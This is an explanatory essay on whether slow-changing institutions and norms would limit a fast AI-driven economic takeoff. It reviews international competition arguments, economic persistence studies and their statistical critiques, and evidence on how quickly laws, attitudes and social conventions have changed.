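If one country rewrites its rules to make full use of AI and grows much faster than a country that does not, the second may have to copy it or lose power. Firms could face the same choice. A few fast institutions could then be enough for a fast takeoff, even if most were slow. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, competition with China leads the American government to deploy AI throughout the military and in policymaking. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that a delay of more than about a year would be "slow-motion national suicide" if full automation meant growth of 50 per cent a year and half-hearted automation 25 per cent.

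Some pressure of this kind already exists. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a model for extra testing may lose customers to a less cautious one, and that companies can move to countries with looser rules. Foreign pressure has also contributed to very fast reform, as in Japan after 1868. Even so, competition would force rapid change only if the gains from AI were large, visible and hard to block.

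The argument depends heavily on how much faster the reformer grows. With Alexander's figures, a reformer that started level with its rival would be twice its size in just under four years. A single year of slower growth would leave the rival about 17 per cent smaller than the reformer, which is serious but hardly suicide. If AI raised growth only from 3 to 4 per cent, however, the reformer would need about 72 years to become twice as big, and competition would take generations to force other countries to adapt. So the argument can't show by itself that an economic takeoff would be fast, because it assumes that countries which adapt will grow extremely quickly.

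Soon after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, Anton Leicht questioned this kind of momentum in *Three Notes on 'Situational Awareness'*. He argued that markets would give too little incentive for such rapid progress and that governments were unlikely to act decisively at the right time. His point about markets looks weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic together earn over $100 billion a year, but the one about governments still matters because factories and special zones depend on their help.

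Rivals also have to notice the gains, which has not been easy so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. Sarma and colleagues describe a trial in which experienced programmers were 19 per cent slower with the AI tools of early 2025 but believed they had been 20 per cent faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, and nobody could overlook an economy growing by 50 per cent a year. But secrecy could hide the early stages of a takeoff. If companies keep their best models to themselves, as in *AI 2027*, other countries have little reason to reform until they find out.

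People can also block obvious gains. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, although neighbouring France got most of its electricity from nuclear power. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues quote. They warn that political and social barriers could stop an acceleration of AI altogether.

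Leading countries may also try to block their rivals. Amodei recommends that democracies restrict their adversaries' access to advanced chips, and a country without those chips can't catch up just by changing its laws. An early lead in AI doesn't guarantee lasting power either. Sarma and colleagues cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that past technological revolutions favoured the countries that were best at spreading a new technology through their economies, whether or not they had pioneered it. If Ding is right, good institutions are a large part of what makes a country competitive, and a secret breakthrough in one laboratory may matter less than Aschenbrenner expects.

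### Where the two cases part

People on both sides could accept most of these facts and still disagree about the following questions.

- **How slow are the institutions that a takeoff would need?** A government might change its rules for drug trials or data centres within a few years, whereas norms of trust and authority might take generations to change.
- **Can a crisis or a foreign rival force reform?** The competition argument assumes that it can, and that the new rules would work well enough to keep.
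- **How far can a company get before it needs outside help?** Sarma and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI research AI systems do themselves. They add that a rising share might be only what it takes to keep progress at its present speed.
- **Can AI shorten the waiting?** Sarma and colleagues think this will be hard to settle in advance, partly because today's systems may be a poor guide to much more capable ones.
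- **How much would early reformers gain?** An extra percentage point of growth would put little pressure on other countries, but an extra 25 points would be very hard to ignore.
- **Would people accept the changes?** Alexander expects superintelligent AI to win them over, while Amodei doesn't think it would be ethical to coerce those who refuse.

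## Evidence that institutions and norms last for centuries

Over the past 25 years or so, economists have published many papers that link conditions in a place today to something that happened there long ago, sometimes several centuries earlier. These persistence studies supply some of the most striking numbers for premise 2, that institutional change takes generations. The argument is that if people still live with the effects of a medieval massacre or a colonial labour law, societies cannot remake themselves in a decade or two. Critics doubt many of the results, and even the sound ones may not measure how fast institutions can change.

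### How a persistence study works

A researcher collects two main facts about each of a large number of places, such as towns or districts. One is about the past, such as whether townspeople killed Jewish residents in 1349, and the other is a later outcome, such as how the town voted in 1928. The researcher then uses a regression to estimate how much the outcome differs, on average, between places with different pasts, after allowing for other recorded differences such as altitude or distance from the sea.

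Researchers often express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely values are spread, so that they can compare studies of different subjects. If an effect is 0.2, places that score one standard deviation higher on the historical measure score, on average, 0.2 standard deviations higher on the modern one.

A correlation of this kind may have a common cause. For example, a good harbour could have made a town both self-governing in 1200 and rich today. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which something close to chance decided which places an event affected. They also use instruments, which are third factors that influenced the historical event and could have affected the modern outcome only through that event.

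If a historical event did cause a present-day difference, the effect might have lasted through laws, roads or family upbringing. To separate these, some researchers compare migrants and their children who live in the same place under the same laws but whose families come from different places. If they still differ in line with their ancestors' history, their parents probably passed something on. Jaime Sevilla, in the review *Persistence*, treats a robust correlation, a natural experiment and a study of immigrants' children as the ideal combination. Sevilla found good enough evidence on family transmission in only two of the seven papers reviewed.

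### Five long legacies

A much-cited natural experiment comes from Peru. From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish authorities ran the *mita*, a forced labour system that required more than 200 indigenous communities to send a seventh of their adult men to silver and mercury mines. Communities outside the mita's boundary were exempt. Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, compared districts on either side of a stretch of the boundary where the land and the population were otherwise alike. In 2001, almost 190 years after the system ended, households on the mita side consumed about 25 per cent less, and stunted growth was about 6 percentage points more common among children there.

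Dell traces the effect to land ownership and roads. Colonial officials discouraged large estates in mita districts because landowners would have competed with the mines for workers. Outside those districts, large landowners had secure property and enough political influence to get roads built, and small farmers still use those roads to reach markets.

In some German towns, hatred of Jews appears to have persisted for almost 600 years. When the Black Death arrived in 1348–50, many Christians accused Jews of poisoning wells, and mass killings took place in 218 of the 299 towns with records of a Jewish community. Voigtlaender and Voth (2011), in *Persecution Perpetuated*, found that attacks on Jews in the 1920s were six times as likely in towns with a history of such killings, and that the Nazi Party's share of the vote in 1928 was 1.5 times as high. They treat the medieval killings as a sign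 of a local hatred that people passed down, even though few Jews lived in Germany for much of the time in between. They do not argue that the killings caused the later attacks.

*Persistence* (Voth 2020), an economist's survey of the field, describes a study by Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales of Italian cities that governed themselves in the Middle Ages. They argue that self-government created a culture of civic responsibility that still benefits these cities. Their modern measures include the number of non-profit organisations and how often pupils cheat in maths exams. They used the presence of a bishop as an instrument for self-government, because a bishop could hold citizens to their agreements by threatening to excommunicate them, which made it easier for a city to become independent.

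Sevilla could not reproduce the results for non-profits or cheating. A result that received less attention in the original paper held up better: former free cities were more likely to win a gold medal for resisting the Fascists and Nazis in 1943–45, nearly 770 years after the date by which the study counts them as free. The correlation was 0.37 standard deviations, and the effect was 0.11 when Sevilla used the bishops to estimate the causal part.

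Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested the economist Ester Boserup's idea that the plough gave men more power within the household. Ploughing takes a lot of upper-body strength, so men did more of the field work where farmers adopted it. In countries whose people traditionally used the plough, fewer women had or sought paid work in 2000. Sevilla puts this correlation at 0.32 standard deviations, but it was no longer significant after a correction for the number of outcomes in the paper. Most of the farming records date from 1800 to 1950, though ploughing is much older. The effect almost disappeared among immigrants' daughters in the United States, which suggests that the conditions women live in matter more here than what their parents taught them.

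Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon also studied the African slave trades of 1400 to 1900. Most of the people who captured slaves were themselves African, so distrust of outsiders, and even of neighbours and relatives, could keep a person safe. In surveys from 2005, members of ethnic groups that had lost more people to the slave trades reported less trust. Sevilla estimates a correlation of 0.19 standard deviations and, using distance from the coast as an instrument, a causal effect of 0.10. About 43 per cent of the respondents had moved away from their group's historic home. Their ancestry mattered roughly three times as much as the history of the place they now lived in. But Sevilla's causal estimate was no longer significant without the respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria, who made up about a quarter of the sample.

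Historians of Peru have since challenged Dell's result. Abad and Maurer (2025), in *The long shadow of history?*, followed 500 indigenous settlements and found that the effects of forced labour had nearly disappeared before colonial rule ended. In a blog post about the work, *The arm of history is long, but not always strong*, they report that the population of affected communities fell for about a century and then recovered. They found no lasting difference in land ownership, literacy, roads or night-time lighting. They also found no clear mita boundary. Communities that sent workers were mixed in with communities that did not, so they think Dell misclassified some districts.

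A similar institution seems to have had the opposite effect in Colombia. The Spanish crown gave some settlers there an *encomienda*, the right to demand labour and tribute from local people. According to *Encomienda, the Colonial State, and Long-Run Development in Colombia* (2026), municipalities that had one in 1560 are now richer and better educated than those that did not, and have lower infant mortality. The paper's explanation is that places without an encomienda often had no local government for centuries. Even if brutal institutions have lasting effects, we can't safely assume what those effects will be.

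### Why neighbouring towns can mislead

The credibility of persistence studies usually rests on large t-statistics. A t-statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. If there is no real effect and the places are independent, a t-statistic above 2 or below −2 occurs only about 5 per cent of the time. Persistence studies often report values of 4 or 5, which look far too large to be due to chance.

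But towns are rarely independent of their neighbours. Villages in the same valley tend to have similar soil, religion and incomes, a pattern statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. Ten villages that closely resemble each other may provide little more information than one. Broad geographic trends cause a related problem. In Italy, for example, many things change from north to south, so two of them can be strongly correlated even though neither influences the other.

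Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, used simulated data to show how serious this can be. They placed 250 towns at random on a square and gave each town two random numbers, one for its history and one for a modern outcome. Nearby towns received similar numbers, but history had no effect on the outcome. In repeated simulations, an ordinary regression still produced a t-statistic above 2 in 38 per cent of cases, above 3 in 21 per cent and above 4 in 8 per cent. A researcher would have needed a threshold of 4.4 to keep false positives to the usual 5 per cent. For estimating an average, 250 such towns provide only about as much information as 12 independent ones.

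Conley and Kelly then re-tested 30 persistence studies from leading journals. They took one of the main regressions from each study, choosing the version with the most control variables, and added terms for broad geographic patterns. They also grouped the places into a few large regions, usually four, to avoid counting close neighbours as separate evidence.

Most of the original papers reported p-values of about 0.001 or less, meaning that if there were no effect, a result at least that strong would occur about one time in 1,000 or less often. In the re-test, only two of the 30 effects were significant at the 5 per cent level, and two more at the 10 per cent level. When Conley and Kelly estimated the effects separately for each region, two-thirds of the studies had at least one region where the effect was in the opposite direction.

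The table compares how the five legacies fared. A dash means that the study was not in that review.

| Study | Approximate gap | Correlation in standard deviations (Sevilla) | p-value (Conley and Kelly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced labour and consumption in Peru | 190 years | – | 0.19 |
| Medieval pogroms and interwar antisemitism | 570 years | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Free Italian cities and wartime resistance | 770 years | 0.37 | – |
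| The plough and women's work | 50 to 200 years or more | −0.32 | 0.18 |
| Slave trades and trust | 100 to 600 years | −0.19 | 0.58 |

For the pogrom study, Sevilla used violence against Jews as the outcome, while Conley and Kelly used the Nazi vote. The pogrom study was one of the two that were significant only at the 10 per cent level.

Because the re-test uses only four regions, a t-statistic has to reach 3.2, instead of about 2, to count as significant, so a real effect of moderate size could easily fail the test. Conley and Kelly stress that an insignificant result does not show that an effect is absent. They write that history may matter as much as these studies suggest or hardly at all, and that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

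### What survives the criticism

In his survey, Hans-Joachim Voth defends the field against an earlier version of this critique, which Morgan Kelly published alone in 2019. Voth co-authored the pogrom study, so he has a stake in the argument, but his objections are specific. Kelly tested the first regression in each paper, which is usually the simplest. Economists often control for region in later regressions because neighbouring places are alike.

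Controls can greatly change the result of Kelly's test. Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann found that people in nineteenth-century Prussia were more literate in counties with more Protestants. When Voth applied Kelly's method to the study's simplest regression, random noise beat the real data 56 per cent of the time, but with the study's full set of controls it did so only 1 per cent of the time. Voth also objected that Kelly had picked the weakest of several outcomes for the pogrom study, and argued that a standard correction for spatial autocorrelation was good enough.

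The 2024 re-test addresses some of these complaints. It uses the fullest set of controls, so the complaint about simple regressions no longer applies, and the Prussian result still has a p-value of 0.12. Voth recommends the standard correction, which Timothy Conley devised in 1999, but Conley and Kelly now report that it still produces too many false positives when places resemble each other over long distances. The complaint about the choice of outcome still partly applies, because they again tested one regression per paper and used the Nazi vote for the pogrom study. They say that other regressions in the same papers might hold up better.

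Voth agrees with the critics on some points. Researchers can choose from a huge number of historical events and modern outcomes. Someone who compared 20 events with 20 outcomes would have 400 pairs to test, and about 20 would look significant by chance. Researchers can then easily think of a story to explain those pairs. Voth suggests that they register their hypotheses in advance, as economists who run field experiments often do.

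Sevilla is more confident than Conley and Kelly that some effects are real. Sevilla considered the cleanest case to be a study by Jonathan Schulz and colleagues, which links centuries under the medieval Western Church, and its campaign against cousin marriage, to individualism today. The link also held among the children of immigrants. But the related regression in the 2024 re-test, of individualism on the strength of kinship ties, had a p-value of 0.28.

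Sevilla found an average correlation of about 0.28 standard deviations across the seven papers, and an average of about 0.11 for the estimates that tried to isolate cause and effect. Both figures are probably too high, because Sevilla chose the results from each paper that held up best when checked.

These effects are also smaller than they may sound. In a regression with one cause, the share of variation it explains is the square of its standardised effect. Even if the averages are right, an effect of 0.28 means that the historical event explains only about 8 per cent of the variation between places, and an effect of 0.11 means about 1 per cent.

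There is moderate evidence that some events have effects that last for centuries, but much weaker evidence about how large those effects are. Even so, the effects would be a reason to doubt a fast takeoff if they showed how quickly institutions can change.

### Why a long half-life is not a speed limit

One way to turn these results into a speed is to calculate a half-life, the time it takes for half of an effect to disappear. Suppose an event at first had an effect of one standard deviation, which then faded at a steady rate until 0.28 was left after 600 years. If *h* is the half-life in years, then

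0.28 = (½)^(600/*h*)

*h* = 600 × ln 2 / ln(1/0.28) ≈ 330 years.

At that rate, about 2 per cent of the effect would fade in a decade, and nine-tenths of it would take almost 1,100 years to fade. With the smaller causal figure of 0.11, the half-life would be about 190 years. If an AI takeoff had to wait for norms to change at either speed, the takeoff would take centuries.

But the starting value in this calculation is a guess, because nobody measured these effects when they began. If an effect started at 0.28, it has not faded at all. The assumption that effects fade steadily is also a guess. Sevilla found no clear link between the length of the gap and the size of the effect, though seven very different studies are too little evidence to rule one out or confirm it.

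The main problem, which better data would not solve, is that a half-life measures only how fast an effect faded under past conditions. The effect might have faded much faster under different ones. In most of these places, nobody was making a sustained effort to remove it, and many people may not have known that it existed.

Old patterns sometimes disappeared where conditions changed. Voigtlaender and Voth found no link between medieval and modern antisemitism in towns that had grown quickly, or in towns of the Hanseatic League, a trading alliance whose merchants had good reason to get on with outsiders. In Peru, Agüero and Campanario (2023) found that the gap between mita districts and others had widened over the previous two decades, but that cash payments to poor households across the country had eliminated it among the youngest and the poorest. If they are right, a policy that was not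 aimed at the legacy of forced labour removed part of it within about 20 years. The payments raised incomes, though, and may not have changed norms.

Voth describes a more general version of this idea from Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn, who argue that copying one's parents is more useful when the world stays the same than when it keeps changing. People whose ancestors lived through more variable climates between 500 and 1900 attach less importance to tradition today. People might therefore give up customs more easily during a takeoff than in more stable times. But the climate varied over many generations, so the finding does not show that people drop their traditions within a few years of a shock.

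Persistence studies also measure differences between places, which can last even while every place changes. Suppose that 10 per cent of women in one region have paid jobs and 20 per cent in another. Fifty years later, the figures are 60 and 70 per cent. The gap is still ten points, although the share of women with paid jobs has risen by fifty points in both regions. A persistence study that used only the later figures would find the old gap but miss this much larger change.

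The reason is clear from the equation that such studies estimate. In its simplest form it is

*y* = *c* + *βx* + error,

where *y* is the modern outcome in a place, *x* is its history, and *β* is the effect of that history. Anything that changed equally everywhere goes into the constant *c*, which the researchers have no reason to discuss. They report *β*, but a limit on the speed of change would be a limit on how fast *c* can move.

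Expressing effects in standard deviations can hide the fact that differences are shrinking. If every gap between regions shrank by nine-tenths, so would the standard deviation, and the standardised effect would stay the same. A region that went from ten points below the average to one point below would look just as far behind as before.

Some differences in national income have lasted for centuries despite enormous growth. According to Voth, income per person in 1500 explains about 20 per cent of the variation between countries in 1998. Almost all of those countries became much richer in between. Attitudes can also change quickly, and Voth notes that views on subjects such as smoking, women's work and homosexuality have changed almost beyond recognition in about 40 years.

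A link across centuries does not always mean that a norm survived. After 1945 the Soviet Union took over the German city of Königsberg, now Kaliningrad, and nearly all of its German residents fled or were expelled. Yet the pattern of self-employment across industries in the area was broadly similar in 1925 and 2010. The Russians who replaced the Germans could not have inherited this pattern from German parents, and Voth thinks geography and the surviving factories explain it better.

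Sometimes people revive an old grievance after a long period in which it had little effect on their behaviour. Austrian towns that suffered in the Turkish invasions of 1529 and 1683 voted much like other towns for most of the twentieth century. From 2005 the far-right Freedom Party campaigned against Turkish membership of the European Union, and its support rose most in those towns. Voters changed their behaviour within a few years, after politicians reminded them of the invasions, but a simple persistence study would find a link over more than 300 years.

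A related problem with the Peruvian case is that the mita, a formal institution, ended in 1812. Dell's study concerns the damage it left behind, such as missing roads and insecure land rights. The study shows that the effects of a rule can long outlast the rule, but not that the rule itself was hard to change. Many of the reforms that AI might require, such as a new procedure for approving drugs, would not have to wait until all the effects of the old rules had disappeared.

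Finally, researchers tend to look for things that survived. Voth points out that economists rarely publish papers in which a plausible legacy turns out to have vanished. For example, witch-hunts might well have affected attitudes to women for centuries, as pogroms seem to have affected attitudes to Jews, but Voth knew of no paper that showed this, perhaps because the link does not exist. Abad and Maurer say that they spent many years and tried three journals before they could publish their finding that the effects of forced labour had faded. Past institutions and norms probably had a much shorter average half-life than the ones in well-known papers.

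Persistence studies are better evidence that a takeoff would be uneven than that it would be slow. If places with different histories still differ in trust or road quality, they may also adopt AI at different rates, but all of them could change faster than ever before.

### What would measure the maximum speed

To find out how fast institutions can change, researchers would have to measure the same rule or norm in the same place at regular intervals, so that a change common to every region would show up. For a law, they would need to check how officials and citizens behaved, because a government can rewrite a law in a day without changing what anybody does.

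They would also have to focus on places where people had strong reasons to change and the power to do it, because average speeds over calm periods reveal little about how fast institutions can change under those conditions. A fair sample would include reforms that failed or that people later reversed, since a list of famous successes would be as misleading as a list of surviving legacies. Comparison with a similar place that did not attempt the reform would help show how much would have changed anyway.

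The institutions should also resemble those that a takeoff might need. A rapid change in the names parents give their children is weak evidence of how fast a country could rebuild its courts or its system for approving medicines. Even the fastest relevant case would set only a lower bound on how quickly people can change an institution, since they might go faster with better tools or a stronger motive.

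## How fast culture changes compared with laws

Researchers have found that attitudes and customs change at very different speeds. Some behaviour changes within months of people learning what their neighbours think, while some differences of opinion would take another century to close at their recent pace. Premise 2, that institutional change takes generations, may therefore hold for only some norms, and it is weakest for laws.

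### Who can change a rule

Roland argues that laws and norms differ mainly in whether anyone has the authority to change them. A parliament can replace an electoral system with a single vote, but no one has that power over a norm. If a president told people to stop tolerating corruption, each person would still have to guess whether everyone else would stop. Roland adds that many norms have roots in religions whose basic teachings have changed little for centuries, though he allows for exceptions such as the tolerance of smoking.

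He places legal systems in between. A legislature can rewrite any one law overnight, but the law works only if officials apply it and the public accepts it. *Theoretical Underpinnings*, a survey of research on institutions and development, reports that judges in Mali often settle rural inheritance disputes with a compromise between the statute and local custom. What a daughter inherits therefore depends partly on what her village thinks she should, even though the written law is the same throughout the country.

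A "fast-moving" institution changes quickly once change begins, but it may be a long time before change begins. Roland argues that where a few people hold most of the power, political change tends to be rare and abrupt. English kings had to share power with their lords, and the English system adjusted in many steps, whereas French kings eventually became absolute rulers, and it took a revolution to change the system.

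Roland compares sudden reform to an earthquake. Norms and beliefs shift a little every year while the laws stay the same, and the strain builds until the laws change suddenly. Without that shift in beliefs, even a successful revolt may change little. Chinese peasants rebelled many times and sometimes overthrew the emperor, but most of them wanted a more just emperor, so successful revolts usually brought a new ruler or dynasty and kept the same form of government.

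This theory is hard to test, because after any sudden reform a historian can find some pressure that had been building. But it is a reason not to judge the speed of reform by how long a law has stayed the same. A licensing rule that has lasted 60 years may be close to collapse or may last another 60.

### Why borrowed laws often fail

A country can change its laws quickly by copying another country's. Roland expects this to fail often, because imported rules depend on norms that the importing country may not share. European institutions worked well in colonies where European settlers brought their own culture. They did much less for growth in Africa, or in India, where the caste system was deeply rooted.

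Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, tested a similar idea on 49 countries. Ten had developed their legal systems largely by themselves, and 39 had imported theirs, mostly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. They called an importing country receptive if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or if its people already knew the legal tradition. Japan qualified because its drafters compared French and German models and left room for local custom. Colombia copied a Spanish commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. Colombia dropped the rule that new companies needed state approval, apparently without considering the effects, and brought it back decades later, by which time most other countries had relaxed it.

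Berkowitz and his coauthors then combined ratings from 1980 to 1995 of courts, corruption and the security of property and contracts into one index. With other factors held constant, the 28 unreceptive countries scored 0.7 standard deviations lower than the rest. The receptive importers did about as well as the countries that had written their own laws. Countries with weaker legal institutions also had lower incomes, and the estimates imply that weaker institutions lowered income per person in the unreceptive countries by about 60 per cent.

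The comparison is imperfect because settler colonies, which count as receptive, differ from a country such as Peru in far more than how they acquired their law. The researchers also had to judge which countries had adapted the laws they borrowed. Still, the result fits Roland's theory and suggests a limit on how much a government could gain by copying a rival's AI laws. It could pass the same liability statute within months, but if local judges and insurers didn't understand it, businesses might be no more willing to rely on AI than before.

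### East Germans after 1990

German reunification changed laws and attitudes at very different speeds. In October 1990 East Germany became part of the Federal Republic and adopted its political and economic system almost at once. *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2006) examined whether opinions changed too. It used a large household survey in which respondents said, in 1997 and 2002, whether the state or private bodies should provide financial security in five situations, such as unemployment, illness and old age.

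People who had lived in the East were more likely to say the state, even when the researchers compared people with similar incomes, jobs and education. The difference was largest among older people, who had spent more years under communism. It also shrank between the two surveys. About a third of this convergence came from younger people replacing older ones, and the rest came from individuals changing their minds. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that the difference would almost disappear in 20 to 40 years if it kept shrinking at the same rate.

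The gap between East and West Germans narrowed more slowly after 2002. In 1997 it was between 15 and 18 percentage points, depending on the question, and it shrank by about 4 to 6 points over the next five years. But between 2002 and 2017, only views on unemployment moved significantly closer. On support for the sick, the gap closed by just 1.5 points in those 15 years and was still almost 10 points. At that pace, closing it would take about another century. Young people born after reunification also tended to favour the state more if their parents came from the East.

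Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, question how much of the gap communism created. The border followed the boundaries of older German states and provinces, and the two sides differed before the war. In December 1924 the Communist Party won 5 per cent of the vote in the future West and nearly twice that in the future East. About a fifth of the eastern population moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left were probably less sympathetic to communism than those who stayed.

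This criticism matters less for the speed of change after 1990, because convergence starts from whatever gap existed then. Becker and colleagues consider this convergence some of the better evidence that a political system affects opinions. They also report that easterners and westerners came to trust institutions about equally, but easterners still trusted other people less. If trust in machines resembles trust in institutions such as courts or banks, it may change faster than trust in other people.

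### Which attitudes immigrants' families keep

A new country's laws apply to immigrants from the first day, but their families' attitudes may take generations to change. Giavazzi, Petkov and Schiantarelli (2019), in *Culture*, used American surveys from the late 1970s to 2014 to follow seven groups, including people of Irish, Italian, Polish and Mexican descent. They could not trace real families over a century, so they built an artificial line of descent from immigrants born between 1892 and 1916 to people born after 1967 whose families had been in the country for at least four generations.

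For each attitude, they measured how far each group stood from the American norm, defined as the average among established families of European descent. They then counted the groups that had closed at least half of their original distance.

| Attitudes | Groups that had halved the gap by the second generation | By the fourth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation (whether others are trustworthy, fair and helpful) | 33% | 81% |
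| Family | 43% | 67% |
| Gender roles | 43% | 64% |
| Sexual behaviour | about 43% | 43% |
| Role of government | about 43% | 43% |

Giavazzi and colleagues suggest that people give up an inherited attitude sooner when it makes dealing with the majority harder. Someone who distrusts everybody will miss out on jobs and business deals, whereas an unusual view on premarital sex does little harm at work. Parents may also try harder to pass on moral and religious views. Among the questions about gender, opinions about working mothers converged faster than opinions about women in politics.

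With only seven groups, each group accounts for 14 percentage points on any question, so small differences in the table mean little. The immigrants were joining a majority with a settled norm they could copy, and they had much to gain from copying it, yet most groups took more than two generations to halve the gap in trust. No country has a settled norm about letting AI run a hospital, so its citizens would have to develop one.

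### Whether upheaval loosens tradition

*Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (Giuliano and Nunn, 2021) uses a simple model to explain why unstable climates are linked to weaker traditions. Each person chooses between two actions, only one of which suits the current environment. The right action raises a person's payoff by *b*, and the wrong one lowers it by the same amount. Some people find out which action is right, which reduces their payoff by *k*. Traditionalists avoid that reduction by copying a random member of the previous generation.

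In each generation there is a probability *p* of a shock that redraws the environment at random, so that the old action may no longer suit it. Copying works well if somebody recently did the learning and no shock has happened since. If too many people copy, however, they mostly copy one another's outdated choices. In the long run the two groups do equally well, which happens when the share of traditionalists is

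*x* = (1 − *pb*/*k*) / (1 − *p*),

or zero if *p* is at least *k*/*b*. Suppose that learning costs half as much as the right choice earns. With a 10 per cent chance of a shock in each generation, 89 per cent of people follow tradition. With a 30 per cent chance the share is 57 per cent, and at 50 per cent nobody does.

To test the idea, Giuliano and Nunn estimated how much the climate had varied across seventy 20-year generations in the places where people's ancestors lived. They compared this with people's behavior as well as how much people said they valued tradition. Customs such as cousin marriage had persisted less in countries whose people came from less stable climates. In the United States, the children of immigrants from such countries were less likely to marry within their own group or speak its language at home. Indigenous people in North America were also less likely to still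 speak their traditional languages if their ancestors had lived in less stable climates.

Other economists dispute part of this evidence. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, found several major mismatches between the article's description of its regressions on individuals and the computer code. After correcting most of these, they almost always got a smaller effect that was no longer statistically significant. Giuliano and Nunn (2024), in *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"*, replied that their tables were correct and that the critics had mostly proposed different samples. They reran the analysis with each alternative and reported that their conclusions held.

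In the model, a ten-year takeoff would be a single shock within one generation, so the formula can't predict how quickly people would respond to it.

### Norms that collapsed within a generation

For about a thousand years, many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet. Qing emperors tried to ban the practice in the seventeenth century and failed. Yet in Tinghsien, a rural district south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899, and to almost none by 1919.

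The political scientist Gerry Mackie explained this collapse in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996). Families expected a bride to have bound feet, so parents who stopped on their own would have hurt their daughter's chances of marriage, even if every other family privately disliked the custom too. Reformers solved this problem by founding societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet, so a girl with natural feet could expect to find a husband among them. Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates, in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), give more weight to economics. They argue that binding kept girls sitting at home to spin and weave, and that it lost its purpose when factory-made cloth replaced their work, which would mean that technology helped end the custom.

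A norm can survive because people misjudge what others think. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott studied 500 young married men in Riyadh for *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020). In private, 87 per cent agreed that women should be able to work outside the home, but on average the men guessed that only 63 per cent of the others in the room agreed. The researchers told half of the men the true figure. Of those men, 32 per cent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 per cent of the rest. Three to five months later, 16 per cent of the wives of the men who were told had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent in the other group. The two groups did not clearly differ in how many wives had found one.

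American opinion on same-sex marriage changed more gradually. Gallup found that 27 per cent of adults supported it in 1996 and 60 per cent in May 2015, a rise of less than two points a year. The sociologist Dawn Baunach found that most of the change between 1988 and 2010 came from people changing their minds, not from younger people replacing older ones. The law then changed in a single day, as Roland would expect, when a Supreme Court ruling legalised same-sex marriage in every state in June 2015. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck surveyed people before and after the ruling and found that people afterwards thought other Americans were more supportive, but their own opinions had not changed.

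### Why people switch together

In most of these cases, what people were prepared to do depended on what they thought others would do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how this can produce sudden change. In a hypothetical group of 100 doctors who all use AI but hide it from their colleagues, the first will admit it whatever the others do, the second will if one colleague already has, the third if two have, and so on. Once the first doctor speaks, all 100 end up admitting it. But if the second doctor needs two colleagues to go first, nobody follows the first doctor and the norm of secrecy survives. The two groups hold almost identical views, so it would be hard to tell them apart with an opinion poll.

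Damon Centola and colleagues produced such switches in the laboratory for *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). Members of an online group met in random pairs and earned money if they gave the same name to a picture of a face. After each group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who always used a different one. When these people made up about a quarter of the group, most of the others switched, but smaller minorities failed to change the name. The players had no reason to prefer either name, so people with careers or religious beliefs at stake would probably be harder to move.

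Fast change of this kind requires that enough people already prefer the new behaviour, or are willing to adopt it if others do, and that they can find out about one another. When most people really support the old norm, publishing their views will only strengthen it. Kingston and Caballero note that economists use the term "informal constraints" for conventions that help people coordinate, norms that a community enforces, and ethical beliefs that people hold for their own sake. While a convention can change suddenly once enough people expect it to, an ethical belief has to change one person at a time, which may be why German views on the welfare state have moved so slowly.

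### What an economic takeoff would have to change

Some of the changes that AI might require are rules that an authority could rewrite, and others are norms that nobody controls.

| What might have to change | Type | Who could change it | What might slow it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing, such as who may prescribe a drug | Rule | A legislature or regulator | Opposition from the profession |
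| Liability when an AI system causes harm | Rule | A legislature, then the courts | Judges need cases to settle what the law means |
| Government procurement | Rule | Ministers and agencies | Officials fear blame for a bad purchase |
| Trust in machine decisions | Norm | Nobody directly | People want experience, their own or other people's |
| Credit for work done with AI | Norm | Nobody directly, though employers can influence it | Nobody wants to be the first to accept less credit |

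Procurement could change fastest, since a government can alter its own buying rules without waiting for the public to agree. Liability law is slower to change. A statute might require firms to take reasonable care with AI, but courts could take years to decide what that means for an automated diagnosis.

How quickly trust could grow depends on why people withhold it. If patients avoid an AI doctor because they think their friends would disapprove, a published survey might change their behaviour within months, as it did in Riyadh. If they think a human ought to make decisions about life and death, learning what other people think won't help much. They may change their minds only after the technology is in use. *Theoretical Underpinnings* notes that a reform which speeds up growth can change norms indirectly, so AI may erode a norm that seems to stand in its way. That would weaken premise 1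 as well as premise 2, because the takeoff could begin before the norm had changed.

Theoretical computer science is a profession partway through this kind of change. Its researchers publish much of their work at annual conferences, and STOC is one of the most important. The committee for the 2027 meeting adopted experimental rules because, as it explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and name their authors, and each must include a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

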